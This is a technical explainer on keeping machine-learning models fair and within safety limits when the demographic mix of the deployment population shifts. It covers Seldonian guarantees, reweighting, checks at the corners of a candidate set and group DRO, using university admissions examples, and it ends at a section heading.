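# Robust training when the demographic make-up of the deployment population is uncertain

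## Why a model that was safe in training can be unsafe on another population

A machine-learning algorithm fits a rule, called a model, to past examples, and people then apply it to new cases. The people in the new cases often differ from those in the old ones, even if only in how many belong to each demographic group. Robust training under demographic shift is meant to keep a model's behaviour within agreed limits when nobody knows beforehand how large this change will be.

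A university might fit a model to one year's applicants to predict from entrance exams who will do well, and still use it some years later, when the racial mix of the applicants has changed. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) used data of this kind from 43,303 students in Brazil, including their scores on nine entrance exams and their grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters. In one version of the task, the model only had to predict whether a student's GPA would exceed 3.0. This yes-or-no version is easier to reason about.

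Each applicant is described by four variables. The features, X, are the exam scores, which are the model's only input. The label, Y, is 1 if the student's GPA exceeds 3.0 and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y. The fairness attribute, S, is the characteristic on which the model must not discriminate, here sex. The demographic attribute, T, is the characteristic whose proportions in the population may change, here race.

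Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, ran experiments with this same pairing, sex as S and race as T. In general, S and T need not be the same attribute. A university may worry about unfairness to women while migration or a new recruitment drive changes the racial mix of its applicants but not the balance of the sexes. S and T can also be the same, as when the university worries about racial discrimination and the racial mix shifts. Neither has to be a feature the model uses. The law may forbid the university to use an applicant's sex in the decision, but the university will still need a record of it to check how the model treats women.

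### What changes and what stays the same

Write X, Y, S and T for an applicant in the training population and X′, Y′, S′ and T′ for one in the deployment population, where the university actually uses the model. Giguere defines demographic shift by two conditions. First, the proportions of T change:

Pr(T = t) ≠ Pr(T′ = t) for at least one group t.

Second, nothing changes inside a group:

Pr(X = x, Y = y, S = s | T = t) = Pr(X′ = x, Y′ = y, S′ = s | T′ = t) for all x, y, s and t.

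The vector q lists each group's proportion in the deployment population. The second condition, within-group invariance, is a strong one. It requires later applicants from a given racial group to have the same distribution of exam scores as earlier ones, the same chance of success at each score and the same share of women. A scholarship that attracted stronger candidates from one group would violate it, and real populations do change in such ways. When the condition holds, the training and deployment populations combine the same group distributions in different proportions, and q is the only unknown.

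Two other kinds of change are covariate shift and label shift. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the features while the probability of each label, given the features and the sensitive attribute, stays the same. In classical label shift, the frequency of each label changes, while the distribution of features among people with the same label stays the same.

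Demographic shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift and label shift because it usually changes the distributions of features and labels too. The three differ in what they hold fixed. Suppose 70% of applicants in group A would succeed and 50% in group B. If the mix goes from 70% A and 30% B to 40% A and 60% B, the overall success rate falls from 64% to 58%, which looks like label shift. But the successful applicants are now a different mix of A and B, so if the two groups have different exam profiles, the distribution of scores among successful applicants has changed too. Classical label shift assumes that this distribution stays the same.

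### The safety specification

The definition of safety used here comes from the framework that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019. They proposed it because the person who applies a learning algorithm usually has no direct way to specify what it should avoid. On the Brazilian data, three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The difference was roughly 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's web page about the project.

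In the framework the user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, g, which takes a model θ and gives a number. Above zero means unsafe; zero or below means acceptable. Giguere uses the form

g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ,

where H is something observable about the model's treatment of a person, C is a condition that picks out the people who matter, E is the average over the population, and τ is the tolerance. Suppose the university wants a false-positive rate of at most 20% for women: of the women who would not reach a GPA of 3.0, the model may wrongly predict success for no more than one in five. Then H is 1 when the model predicts success and 0 otherwise, C picks out women with Y = 0, and τ is 0.20:

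g(θ) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = female) − 0.20.

Many specifications compare groups instead of capping a rate in one of them. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across the groups of S, up to a tolerance:

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s′)| ≤ τ.

A disparate impact constraint limits the ratio of the same two rates, often requiring the lower rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher. The choice between the two constraints matters most when favourable decisions are rare. For example, rates of 10% and 6% differ by four percentage points, but their ratio is 0.6.

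Equalized odds takes the true label into account. Among people who would succeed, the model must predict success equally often in each group of S, and likewise among people who would not:

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = s) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = s′)| ≤ τ for y = 0 and y = 1.

Barrainkua and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring equalized odds to demographic parity. A model can satisfy demographic parity by giving favourable decisions to random members of the disadvantaged group, regardless of who would succeed. Equalized odds prevents this, but it assumes that the recorded labels are unbiased.

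### Why the promise is only a probability

The university cannot compute g(θ). The false-positive rate belongs to a whole population, and the university has a sample. However large the sample, it might by bad luck contain unusually few of the women whom the model misjudges. An algorithm that had to be certain of safety could hardly ever return a model, so the user also chooses a failure probability δ, say 5%, and the algorithm a must satisfy

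Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets this condition Seldonian. The name comes from Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's laws of robotics demanded certainty and so left the robots paralysed, and that Seldon's remedy was to reason about safety in probabilities.

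D is the only random quantity in the formula. Whether a given model's false-positive rate for women exceeds 20% is a fixed fact, with no probability attached. The 5% describes the training procedure. If the university could draw many complete training sets and run the algorithm on each, at most about one run in twenty would return an unsafe model. So τ and δ are unrelated, even though both are percentages. τ is how much misjudgement the university will tolerate, and δ is how often it will tolerate getting a model that exceeds that amount.

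Thomas and colleagues considered a weaker rule that lets the algorithm return any model that the data suggest is safe with confidence 1 − δ. This rule fails because the algorithm searches through many models. Each unsafe model has a small chance of looking safe by luck, and the search may well pick one that does. In the worst case, the chance of returning an unsafe model grows to δ times the number of models under consideration, which reaches 100% with twenty models and δ = 5%. The condition therefore applies to what the algorithm finally returns.

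A Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found when it has too little data for the confidence that the user demands, or when the user's requirements are impossible to meet. For example, if men and women have different average grades, no model can give both groups the same average prediction and also make the same average error for both. No Solution Found counts as safe by convention, which is reasonable when an existing procedure can continue, such as last year's admissions process at a university. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be usable when someone must act on a new model and has nothing to fall back on. An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies every specification, so a useful one must also find models reasonably often. On the Brazilian grades, the algorithms that Thomas and colleagues tested never returned No Solution Found when the tolerance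 on the difference in average error between men and women was 0.05 grade points and δ was 5%.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

All of this concerns the population that produced D. Let g′ be the same measure with the averages taken over the deployment population. Then

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ does not imply Pr(g′(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the model's false-positive rate for women is 10% in racial group A and 30% in group B. Suppose also that women who would fall short of a 3.0 make up the same share of both groups, so their racial mix matches that of all applicants. If the training population is 70% A and 30% B, the overall rate for women is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%, and the model is safe. If the deployment population is 40% A and 60% B, the rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, and the model is unsafe, even though it treats every applicant exactly as before.

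More data from the training population would not have helped. With an unlimited sample, an algorithm could determine with certainty that this model's rate there is 16%, and return the model every time. The chance of returning an unsafe model would then be zero for the training population and 100% for the deployment population. The 5% accounts only for random variation in samples from one population, not for a change of population.

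Even a small change in the population can make a model unsafe. Thomas and colleagues observe that, as data accumulate, their regression algorithms tend to settle on models whose discrimination is only slightly below the tolerance, because reducing it further would sacrifice accuracy. In the example, the model reaches the limit when the population is split evenly between A and B, so a model trained on a population with 49% B would pass at 19.8% and fail at 20.2% once B reached 51%.

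Some specifications avoid this problem. Where S and T are the same attribute, within-group invariance fixes every rate inside each group, and therefore every comparison between groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, describe a model that gives favourable decisions to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall rate of favourable decisions is 0.8 − 0.4π. This rate falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. A demographic parity constraint across those groups would therefore give the same result at every π, whereas the result of a cap on the overall rate would depend on π.

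Fairness comparisons, including equalized odds, change when S and T differ. If the invented example also includes men, with a false-positive rate of 16% in both racial groups, then men and women have the same false-positive rate in training. At deployment, the women's rate rises to 22% while the men's stays at 16%.

Equalized odds is known as the robust criterion because it holds under a different kind of change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies populations in which the share of positive labels changes within a group, while the features of people with the same label and group stay as they were. For example, a disease may become more common in one community but present with the same symptoms. Equalized odds across those groups then still holds exactly, but demographic parity generally does not. If a model gives a positive prediction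 to 80% of true positives and 20% of true negatives, a group with 50% positives gets positive predictions at a rate of 50%, and the same group with 30% positives gets them at a rate of 38%. Such a change violates within-group invariance, so it is not a demographic shift. Whether a criterion is robust depends on what changes, and for demographic shift also on whether S is the attribute that shifts.

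### What a robust method needs to know

An ordinary Seldonian algorithm takes two inputs, the data and the specification (g, τ and δ). A robust one also needs a candidate set, Q, because the training data can't show what the applicants of a later year will look like. Q contains the populations that the user considers possible at deployment, and the real one is assumed to be among them. Under within-group invariance, a population is a vector of proportions q, so the university might define Q as all populations in which group B makes up between 30% and 60% of applicants. The algorithm must then meet the specification for every population in Q. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm of this kind, called Shifty.

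In the simplest case, the user knows the future proportions exactly, so Q contains a single vector. Giguere considers this often unrealistic and also covers the case where the user can give only a range. Whether a model passes can depend on that range. The model in the example, at 10% for women in group A and 30% in group B, passes if the university is sure that B will stay below 45% of applicants, and fails if B might reach 60%.

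The third input is slightly at odds with the framework's original aim. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues wanted to spare users from needing detailed knowledge of their problem. They criticised robust optimisation, an older family of methods that guard against the worst of several possible environments, because most such methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that very probably contains the real one. Demographic shift brings back part of that requirement, because users must know something about who will apply, even though they need not know which models are unsafe.

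## How the specification and the candidate set become constraints

With unlimited training data, the university would know a model's error rates inside each racial group exactly, and the only unknown would be q, the mix of groups among future applicants. If the specification limits an average, such as women's false-positive rate, the university can check whether a model is safe throughout the candidate set Q by testing only the most extreme populations in it. A model may pass on all of those populations and still fail on one in the middle if the specification compares men with women.

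### From reweighting to a linear inequality

Take a specification of the form g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ, which limits the average of H among the people for whom C holds. Two numbers describe each demographic group t:

p_t = Pr(C | T = t) and m_t = E[H | C, T = t].

In the university's example, C selects women who would earn below a 3.0, and H is 1 when the model wrongly predicts success. So p_t is the share of group t's applicants who are such women, and m_t is the model's false-positive rate among them. Within-group invariance keeps both numbers the same at deployment.

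Giguere shows how to compute the deployment average from training data with importance weights. An importance weight is a factor that makes a training example count as often as it would in a given deployment population. For group t the weight is

w(t) = [q_t p_t / Σ_u q_u p_u] / Pr(T = t | C),

and Giguere's theorem is that E[H′ | C′] = E[w(T) H | C]. The part in square brackets is group t's share, at deployment, of the people for whom C holds. The divisor is the group's share of those people in training. The proof splits the deployment average into one average per group, and then uses within-group invariance to replace each of these with its training counterpart.

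In the earlier example, the mix changed from 70% A and 30% B to 40% A and 60% B, and p was the same in both groups. The weights are 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for A and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for B. The reweighted false-positive rate is 0.7 × 0.57 × 10% + 0.3 × 2 × 30% = 22%, which matches the direct calculation.

The steps from here to the corner rule below are elementary algebra applied to Giguere's theorem. Giguere does not take them, and instead searches Q numerically, because with a finite sample the margin for error also depends on q. Writing the weighted average out group by group gives

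E[H′ | C′] = Σ_t q_t p_t m_t / Σ_t q_t p_t.

The specification requires this to be at most τ. The denominator is positive as long as C holds for anyone at all in the deployment population, so multiplying both sides by it and collecting terms gives

Σ_t q_t p_t (m_t − τ) ≤ 0.

Each group adds a term to this sum. The term is positive if the group's average is above the limit and negative if it is below. Its magnitude grows with the group's size and with the share of members for whom C holds. A population passes if the negative terms offset the positive ones.

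The left-hand side is linear in q. The deployment average also has q in its denominator, so it is not linear in q, but whether it exceeds τ depends only on the sign of a linear expression.

The inequality also allows simpler weights, which don't require the university to work out p_t separately. The university can weight each training applicant by q_t / Pr(T = t), the new proportion of the applicant's group divided by its old one, and add up the weighted values of H − τ over the applicants for whom C holds. The total has the same sign as the inequality's left-hand side.

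The same inequality covers some other specifications. Replacing H and τ by −H and −τ lets it express a minimum instead of a maximum, such as a true-positive rate of at least 70%. C may also depend on the model. If the university wants at most 20% of the applicants who receive a favourable prediction to fall short of a 3.0, then C is Ŷ = 1, and p_t is the share of group t that receives a favourable prediction. This p_t varies between models, but the inequality is still linear in q for any given model.

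If a group was absent from the training data, its weight can't be computed because that would require dividing by zero. The university can still assume the worst case for that group, a false-positive rate of 100%. Suppose the known groups keep their 70–30 mix, with an overall false-positive rate of 16%, and women who would fall short are equally common in all three groups. The model then stays within the 20% cap as long as the new group makes up no more than about 4.7% of applicants.

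### How large group B can become

Return to the model with false-positive rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, and let b be group B's proportion of applicants. If p is the same in both groups, it cancels, and the inequality becomes

(1 − b)(0.10 − 0.20) + b(0.30 − 0.20) ≤ 0,

which holds, as before, until B is half the population.

Equal p is a convenient assumption but often a false one. Suppose that women are half of each group, and that 40% of the women in A but 80% of the women in B would fall short of a 3.0. Then p is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. (Only the ratio matters, so p = 0.4 and p = 0.8 would give the same answer.) The inequality is now

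(1 − b) × 0.2 × (−0.10) + b × 0.4 × 0.10 ≤ 0,

and it holds only until B is a third of the population. At that point A has twice as many applicants as B, but an applicant from A is half as likely to be a woman who would fall short, so such women are evenly split between the groups.

When 40% of applicants come from B, the model's false-positive rate is 21.4%, so it fails. A university that averaged the two groups' false-positive rates by group size alone would get 18%, which would be correct only if p were equal in both groups, and would approve an unsafe model.

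Taturyan and colleagues avoid this complication for the true-positive rate by varying a group's share of people with positive labels instead of its share of the whole population. The overall true-positive rate is then linear in that share. But the user would have to say how the mix of successful applicants might change, which is probably harder to forecast than the mix of all applicants. Taturyan and colleagues also assume less about what stays the same within a group. They hold fixed the distribution of features among people with the same group and label, and the overall frequency of each label, but let the frequency of positive labels within a group change. If they fixed that frequency too, some of the mixes they want to consider would be impossible.

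### Why the corners are enough

A corner of Q is a population in Q that is not a blend of two other populations in Q. If Q contains every population in which 30% to 60% of applicants are from B, its corners are the populations with 30% and 60%. The population with 45% is not a corner because it is an even blend of those two.

Suppose Q has finitely many corners and every population in it is a blend of them. Let f(q) stand for the left-hand side of the linear inequality. Because f is linear, its value at a blend is the same blend of its values at the corners. If Q has corners v₁ to v_K and q = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_K v_K, where the λs are non-negative and add up to 1, then

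f(q) = λ₁ f(v₁) + … + λ_K f(v_K).

An average of numbers that are all zero or less is itself zero or less, so a model passes everywhere in Q if and only if it passes at every corner.

Checking the corners also gives the worst rate in Q, which is the highest rate found at any corner. If τ is set to that rate, every corner meets the limit, so every population in Q does too.

Special cases of this rule have already been published. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a model's average loss over all possible mixtures of known groups. The paper notes that the worst mixture is no worse than the worst single group, because the optimum of a linear program (maximising a linear expression within linear limits) lies at a corner. Taturyan and colleagues prove the two-group version for the overall rate of favourable decisions,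 which is highest and lowest at the two ends of the range of group proportions.

The rule can fail for candidate sets that describe change in another way. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) examines how a change in testing policy would affect a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. One parameter shifts the log-odds that a sick patient gets a test, and another does the same for healthy patients. The model's average loss is linear in the testing probabilities, but those probabilities follow an S-shaped curve as the parameters change, and patients of different ages start from different points on the curve. Extra testing might first raise the loss at some ages and then lower it at others, so the worst policy can lie well inside the range that the user allows. Finding it is a non-convex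 problem, so a search can get stuck at a policy that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. For small changes, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation that efficient solvers can handle.

Demographic shift avoids this difficulty because the unknowns are the proportions themselves.

### What each kind of candidate set requires

The table applies the rule to the model with false-positive rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, with equal p and a tolerance of 20%.

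| Candidate set | What the model must satisfy | Worst false-positive rate in the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One known population, 40% B | 0.6(m_A − τ) + 0.4(m_B − τ) ≤ 0 | 18%, passes |
| Between 30% and 60% B | the linear inequality at 30% B and at 60% B | 22%, fails |
| All mixtures of A and B | m_A ≤ τ and m_B ≤ τ | 30%, fails |

When the user knows the future population exactly, there is one constraint, and it differs from the constraint for the training population only in its weights. It is no stricter in general, and it is more lenient if the groups where the model does badly will make up a smaller share of the future population.

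A user might instead have a few separate forecasts, such as one for each of three possible recruitment policies. Each forecast gives one constraint. A model that satisfies all three constraints is also safe for every blend of the forecasts, so the university doesn't need extra constraints for policies that fall between them.

Intervals are more complicated with more than two groups, because the proportions have to add up to 100%. Suppose group A will make up 30–50% of applicants, B 30–60% and a third group 10–20%. The three proportions cannot all be at their lower limits, which total 70%, or all at their upper limits, which total 130%. At a corner, every group except at most one is at an end of its interval, and the remaining group makes up the rest. This example has four corners. If p is equal and the false-positive rate in the third group is 25%, the rates at the corners are as follows.

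| A | B | Third group | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 23.0% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 23.5% |

The model fails, and the worst population has as few applicants from A and as many from B as the intervals allow.

The number of corners is finite but can grow very quickly with the number of groups. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) gives a maximum of 1,260 for ten groups. This equals 10 × 126, because any one of the ten groups can take the remainder, and there are then 126 ways to put four of the other nine at their upper limits and five at their lower limits. The same reasoning gives 30 for five groups. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) has an example with twenty categories, each with a probability between zero and 10%. Each corner has ten categories at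 10% and ten at zero, so there are 184,756 corners.

Checking a given model does not require listing the corners. The check starts with every group at its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining share of the population to the group with the largest p_t(m_t − τ), moving to the next largest whenever a group reaches its upper limit. The resulting corner maximizes the left-hand side of the linear inequality. In the three-group example, the lower limits leave 30 percentage points to assign. B has the largest value and room for all 30, which gives the population in the last row. A training algorithm has to repeat this check as the model changes, because the worst corner may change too.

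If the user allows all possible mixtures, the corners are the populations that consist of a single group. At each corner, the inequality reduces to p_t(m_t − τ) ≤ 0, so every group in which C ever holds must meet τ by itself. The user then needs no forecast, and the size of p_t no longer matters. The drawback is that the university must guard against a year in which every applicant belongs to group B, even if it knows this will never happen.

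Sagawa and colleagues chose all mixtures over still broader sets, such as all distributions within some statistical distance of the training data, partly because a very broad set can produce an overly pessimistic model, fitted to populations that will not occur. But under demographic shift, the set of all mixtures of the known groups is the largest possible candidate set, so a university that can rule out some mixtures has good reason to do so.

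### A larger candidate set leaves fewer models

Let Θ(Q) be the set of models that meet the specification for every population in Q. Adding a population to Q adds a requirement and keeps the existing ones, so if Q₁ is contained in Q₂, then Θ(Q₂) is contained in Θ(Q₁). This holds whether or not the specification has the linear form.

Three models illustrate the cap on false positives, again with equal p. The first, with the earlier rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, is safe at 40% B but not at 60%. The second, with rates of 12% and 25%, is safe at both 30% B and 60% B, where its overall rates are 15.9% and 19.8%, but fails if Q contains all mixtures. The third, with rates of 24% and 16%, is safe at 60% B but fails at 30% B, where its overall rate is 21.6%. Guarding only against growth in group B would mean accepting the third model, even though it is unsafe if the population stays as it was in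 training.

Enlarging Q sometimes excludes no further models. This happens when the constraint is linear and the added populations are blends of those already in Q, or when all the remaining models are safe in the added populations.

When a larger Q excludes models, the most accurate ones may be among them. A cap on false positives always leaves at least one model, because a model that predicts failure for everyone has no false positives in any population, but that model is useless. If the university also demands a minimum true-positive rate, there may be no model that meets both requirements throughout Q. A Seldonian algorithm would then have to return No Solution Found however much data it had.

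Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, trained classifiers to be fair across a class of reweighted versions of the training sample, and found a trade-off between the robustness of fairness and accuracy. Taturyan and colleagues found something similar when they required the overall rate of favourable decisions to stay near a target at every mix of two groups. This requirement is stricter than demographic parity, which limits how fast the rate changes with the mix but not what the rate is. On Adult Income, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, their method lost more accuracy than competing methods when they made the gap between groups small. Some of that loss may come from minimising a simplified version of the prediction error, which their method also does, rather than from the stricter requirement.

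An overly wide Q can also make training guard against an unrealistic shift. In the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues, if the user doesn't limit how testing can change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A model trained for that hospital would be less accurate in real hospitals, for no benefit.

### Comparing groups when S and T are the same

Comparing groups defined by S involves at least two averages, and it matters a great deal whether S is also the attribute whose proportions change.

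If the constraint compares rates between the same groups whose proportions may change, the deployment proportions q do not appear in it, because within-group invariance fixes each of those rates. The choice of candidate set Q therefore makes no difference as long as both groups are present, and an ordinary Seldonian guarantee for the training population carries over unchanged to deployment. This applies to demographic parity, equalized odds and disparate impact.

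Taturyan and colleagues connect this case with limits on overall averages. With two groups, the overall rate of favourable decisions changes linearly with the second group's share of the population, and the size of the slope is the demographic parity gap. If the gap is 40 percentage points, a 25-point rise in the second group's share changes the overall rate by 10 points, compared with 1.25 points if the gap is 5 points.

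The cap on false positives works in a similar way. The overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so the closer these are, the less the mix matters. A model with a false-positive rate of 16% among women in both A and B has the same overall rate in training as the original model, and passes in every possible mixture. We can therefore make a model robust to demographic shift either by lowering the rate in the worst group or by making the groups' rates more alike.

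### Comparing groups when S and T differ

Now suppose the university wants demographic parity between men and women while the racial mix changes. The algebra again starts from Giguere's reweighting formula and does not reproduce a published theorem. Write a_ts for the share of racial group t that belongs to sex s, and r_ts for the rate at which the model favours people of sex s in group t. The overall rate for sex s is

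R_s(q) = Σ_t q_t a_ts r_ts / Σ_t q_t a_ts.

Call the numerator N_s and the denominator D_s. Both are linear in q. Demographic parity limits the difference between two such fractions, and the fractions generally have different denominators. Clearing them gives

N_s D_s′ − N_s′ D_s ≤ τ D_s D_s′,

together with the same inequality with s and s′ exchanged. These inequalities contain products of proportions, so they are quadratic in q, and the corner rule no longer applies.

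The rule can fail badly. In an extreme example, a model accepts everyone in T group 1 and no one in T group 0. Group 1 is 90% s0 and 10% s1, while group 0 is 10% s0 and 90% s1. The acceptance rates then depend on group 1's share of the population as follows:

| Share of T group 1 | Acceptance rate, s0 | Acceptance rate, s1 | Gap (percentage points) | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
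| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 48.8 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 80.0 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 48.8 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% | 8.2 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

If Q contains all mixtures, its corners are the first and last rows. The gap is zero in both, so a check of the corners would pass this model as perfectly fair. In an even mix, the gap is 80 points. Intervals are no safer. If group 1 makes up between 10% and 90% of the population, the model satisfies a tolerance of 50 points at both corners and exceeds it in the middle. (Nobody would choose a tolerance of 50 points, but a less extreme model can fail in the same way at a smaller one.)

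Within each T group, the model treats s0 and s1 the same. The gap appears only when both T groups are present, because most people in s0 come from the group that the model accepts and most people in s1 come from the group that it rejects. A limit on an average holds for the whole population if it holds in every T group, but this is not true of a limit on a comparison between s0 and s1, so a model can be fair within every T group and still be very unfair in the population as a whole.

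The example can be solved exactly. If π is group 1's share and x = π(1 − π), the gap is

0.8x / (0.09 + 0.64x).

It stays within a tolerance of 10 points only if one of the T groups makes up less than about 1.2% of the population.

The same populations rank differently under a disparate impact constraint, which limits the ratio of the two rates. As group 1 disappears, the gap between the rates shrinks to zero, but the ratio falls towards 1/81 because the model accepts few people and is still far more likely to accept those in s0 than those in s1. The even mix is therefore the worst population for demographic parity, while the worst for disparate impact is one where hardly anyone gets a favourable decision.

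In some cases, checking the corners is still enough. If women make up the same share of every racial group, the denominators D_s do not depend on q, so the difference between the two rates is linear and the limit on its absolute value amounts to two linear inequalities. The same holds for false-positive rates if women who would fall short make up the same share of every racial group, and men who would fall short do too. In the earlier example, with a rate of 16% for men in both groups and 10% or 30% for women, the gap is |20b − 6| percentage points. It is zero at the training mix of 30% B, 6 points at 60% B and 14 points if everyone belongs to B. The largest gap is always at an end of the range.

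With only two demographic groups, an exact check is easy even when testing the corners is not enough. The quadratic inequality has a single unknown, π, so we only need to test the two ends of the interval and the parabola's turning point, if it lies between them. With more groups there are several unknowns, and the search for the worst population can be non-convex, as it was for testing policies.

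A simpler method bounds each rate separately. Each R_s is an ordinary average, so the corners do give its highest and lowest values over Q. Subtracting the lowest value for one sex from the highest value for the other gives an upper bound on the true gap. Giguere uses this approach, with confidence bounds in place of exact rates. It is safe but can be too strict, because the two extremes may belong to different populations. In the example with group 1 between 10% and 90%, the rate for s0 is highest when group 1 makes up 90% of the population, and the rate for s1 is lowest when it makes up 10%. The separate bounds therefore give a bound of 97.6 points on the gap, though no population in Q has a gap above 80. The excess is smaller when Q is narrow. If group 1 makes up between 45% and 55% of the population, the bound is 83.3 points and the true maximum is still 80.

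Giguere uses the sum of a quantity and its negative to illustrate the general problem. The sum is always zero, but a method that bounds the two terms separately returns a range around zero. Tighter bounds would require information about how the terms depend on each other, which Giguere considers difficult to obtain in practice.

This assumes that the share of women within each racial group stays the same. If that share may change, the user can define T as the combination of race and sex, so that q gives the proportion of each combination. This enlarges the candidate set. In the extreme example, it would include a population with a 100-point gap, where everyone in s0 comes from T group 1 and everyone in s1 from T group 0. If Q contains all mixtures of the combinations, the separate bounds are exact, because the racial mixes among women and men can vary independently. Demographic parity then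 requires the model's rate of favourable decisions for women of any race to be within τ of its rate for men of any race, including a different one.

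## Training against the worst population in the set

Shifty uses part of its data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test whether that model meets the specification throughout Q. If the model fails the test, Shifty returns No Solution Found. Other methods use the set of possible populations during training. They find the population on which the current model does worst, adjust the model to do better on it, and repeat. Most of these methods always return a model, and several don't require the model to meet a limit like τ.

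### Group DRO

Training usually minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, averaged over the training data. Each demographic group then influences the model in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss under the worst mixture of the groups. If L_t(θ) is model θ's average loss in group t, the objective is

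min_θ max_q Σ_t q_t L_t(θ),

where q can be any vector of proportions. The sum is linear in q, so by the corner rule the worst mixture is a single group, and the objective amounts to making the highest group loss as low as possible.

An algorithm could simply train on whichever group has the highest loss at the moment, but it might keep jumping from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight for every group and alternate between updating the weights and updating the model. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use updates of the same kind. With the ordinary loss, they are

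q_t ← q_t exp(s L_t(θ)), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, and

θ ← θ − r Σ_t q_t ∇L_t(θ),

where s and r are step sizes. The first update shifts weight towards groups with high loss. The second is an ordinary training step on data reweighted to the mixture q.

To see what the updates do, suppose the university must predict the same GPA for every applicant, and the loss is the squared error. Group A makes up 70% of the training data, and its GPAs average 3.0 with a variance of 0.25. Group B makes up the rest, and its GPAs average 2.6 with a variance of 0.64. Ordinary training predicts 2.88, which gives an average squared error of 0.264 in A and 0.718 in B. With s = 1, the first update raises B's weight from 30% to 40%, and the best prediction for that mixture is 2.84. B has the higher error at every prediction between 2.6 and 3.0, so its weight keeps rising toward 100% and the prediction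 approaches 2.6. If both groups had a variance of 0.25, their errors would be equal at a prediction of 2.8, and the weights would settle at one half each.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex, and found that it also worked well on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In their experiments, a group is a combination of an attribute and a label, such as blond men. The university could likewise define groups by race and success. Group DRO would then also guard against changes in the success rate within a racial group. This requires a weaker assumption than within-group invariance, since only the distribution of features among people with the same race and label must stay the same, but it also enlarges the candidate set.

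### Why small groups cause trouble

Group DRO identifies the worst group by its loss on the training data, but a large neural network can fit those data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves little basis for weighting one group above another. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, group DRO reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs in every group but only 41.1% on new photographs in the worst group, no better than ordinary training. Group DRO outperformed ordinary training once they added strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly.

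Even with regularisation, the gap between performance on training data and on new data was larger in small groups than in large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_t to each group's loss, where n_t is the number of training examples in the group. This adds C/10 for a group of 100 people and C/100 for a group of 10,000, so training gives the small group more weight. The added term resembles the margin that a Seldonian algorithm uses when it tests a model. That algorithm adds enough to the value measured in the data for the total, called a high-confidence upper bound, to be at least as high as the true value with probability 1 − δ or more. In group DRO, the user tunes C, and the term has no associated failure probability.

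Putting heavy weight on a small group has a cost of its own, because the model then depends on the accidents of a few people's data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, worked out the trade-off for a linear regression in which two groups differ only by a constant. Suppose group B makes up a proportion b of the training data and b′ of the deployment population. The best model comes from weighting the data as if B's proportion were about

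(b′ + k b) / (1 + k), with k = σ²(d + 1) / (n Δ² b(1 − b)).

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of features, σ² the variance of the noise and Δ the difference between the groups. In an example with nine exam scores, σ² = 0.25 and Δ = 0.4, B's proportion rises from 30% to 60%. With 2,000 students in its training data, the university should weight the data as if B were 59% of the population. With 200 students, it should use only 52%.

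Holstege and colleagues apply the same idea to group DRO. The adjusted weights are only for fitting the model. A test of the safety specification still has to use the deployment proportions, because otherwise it measures the error rate of the wrong population.

### Leaving out some mixtures

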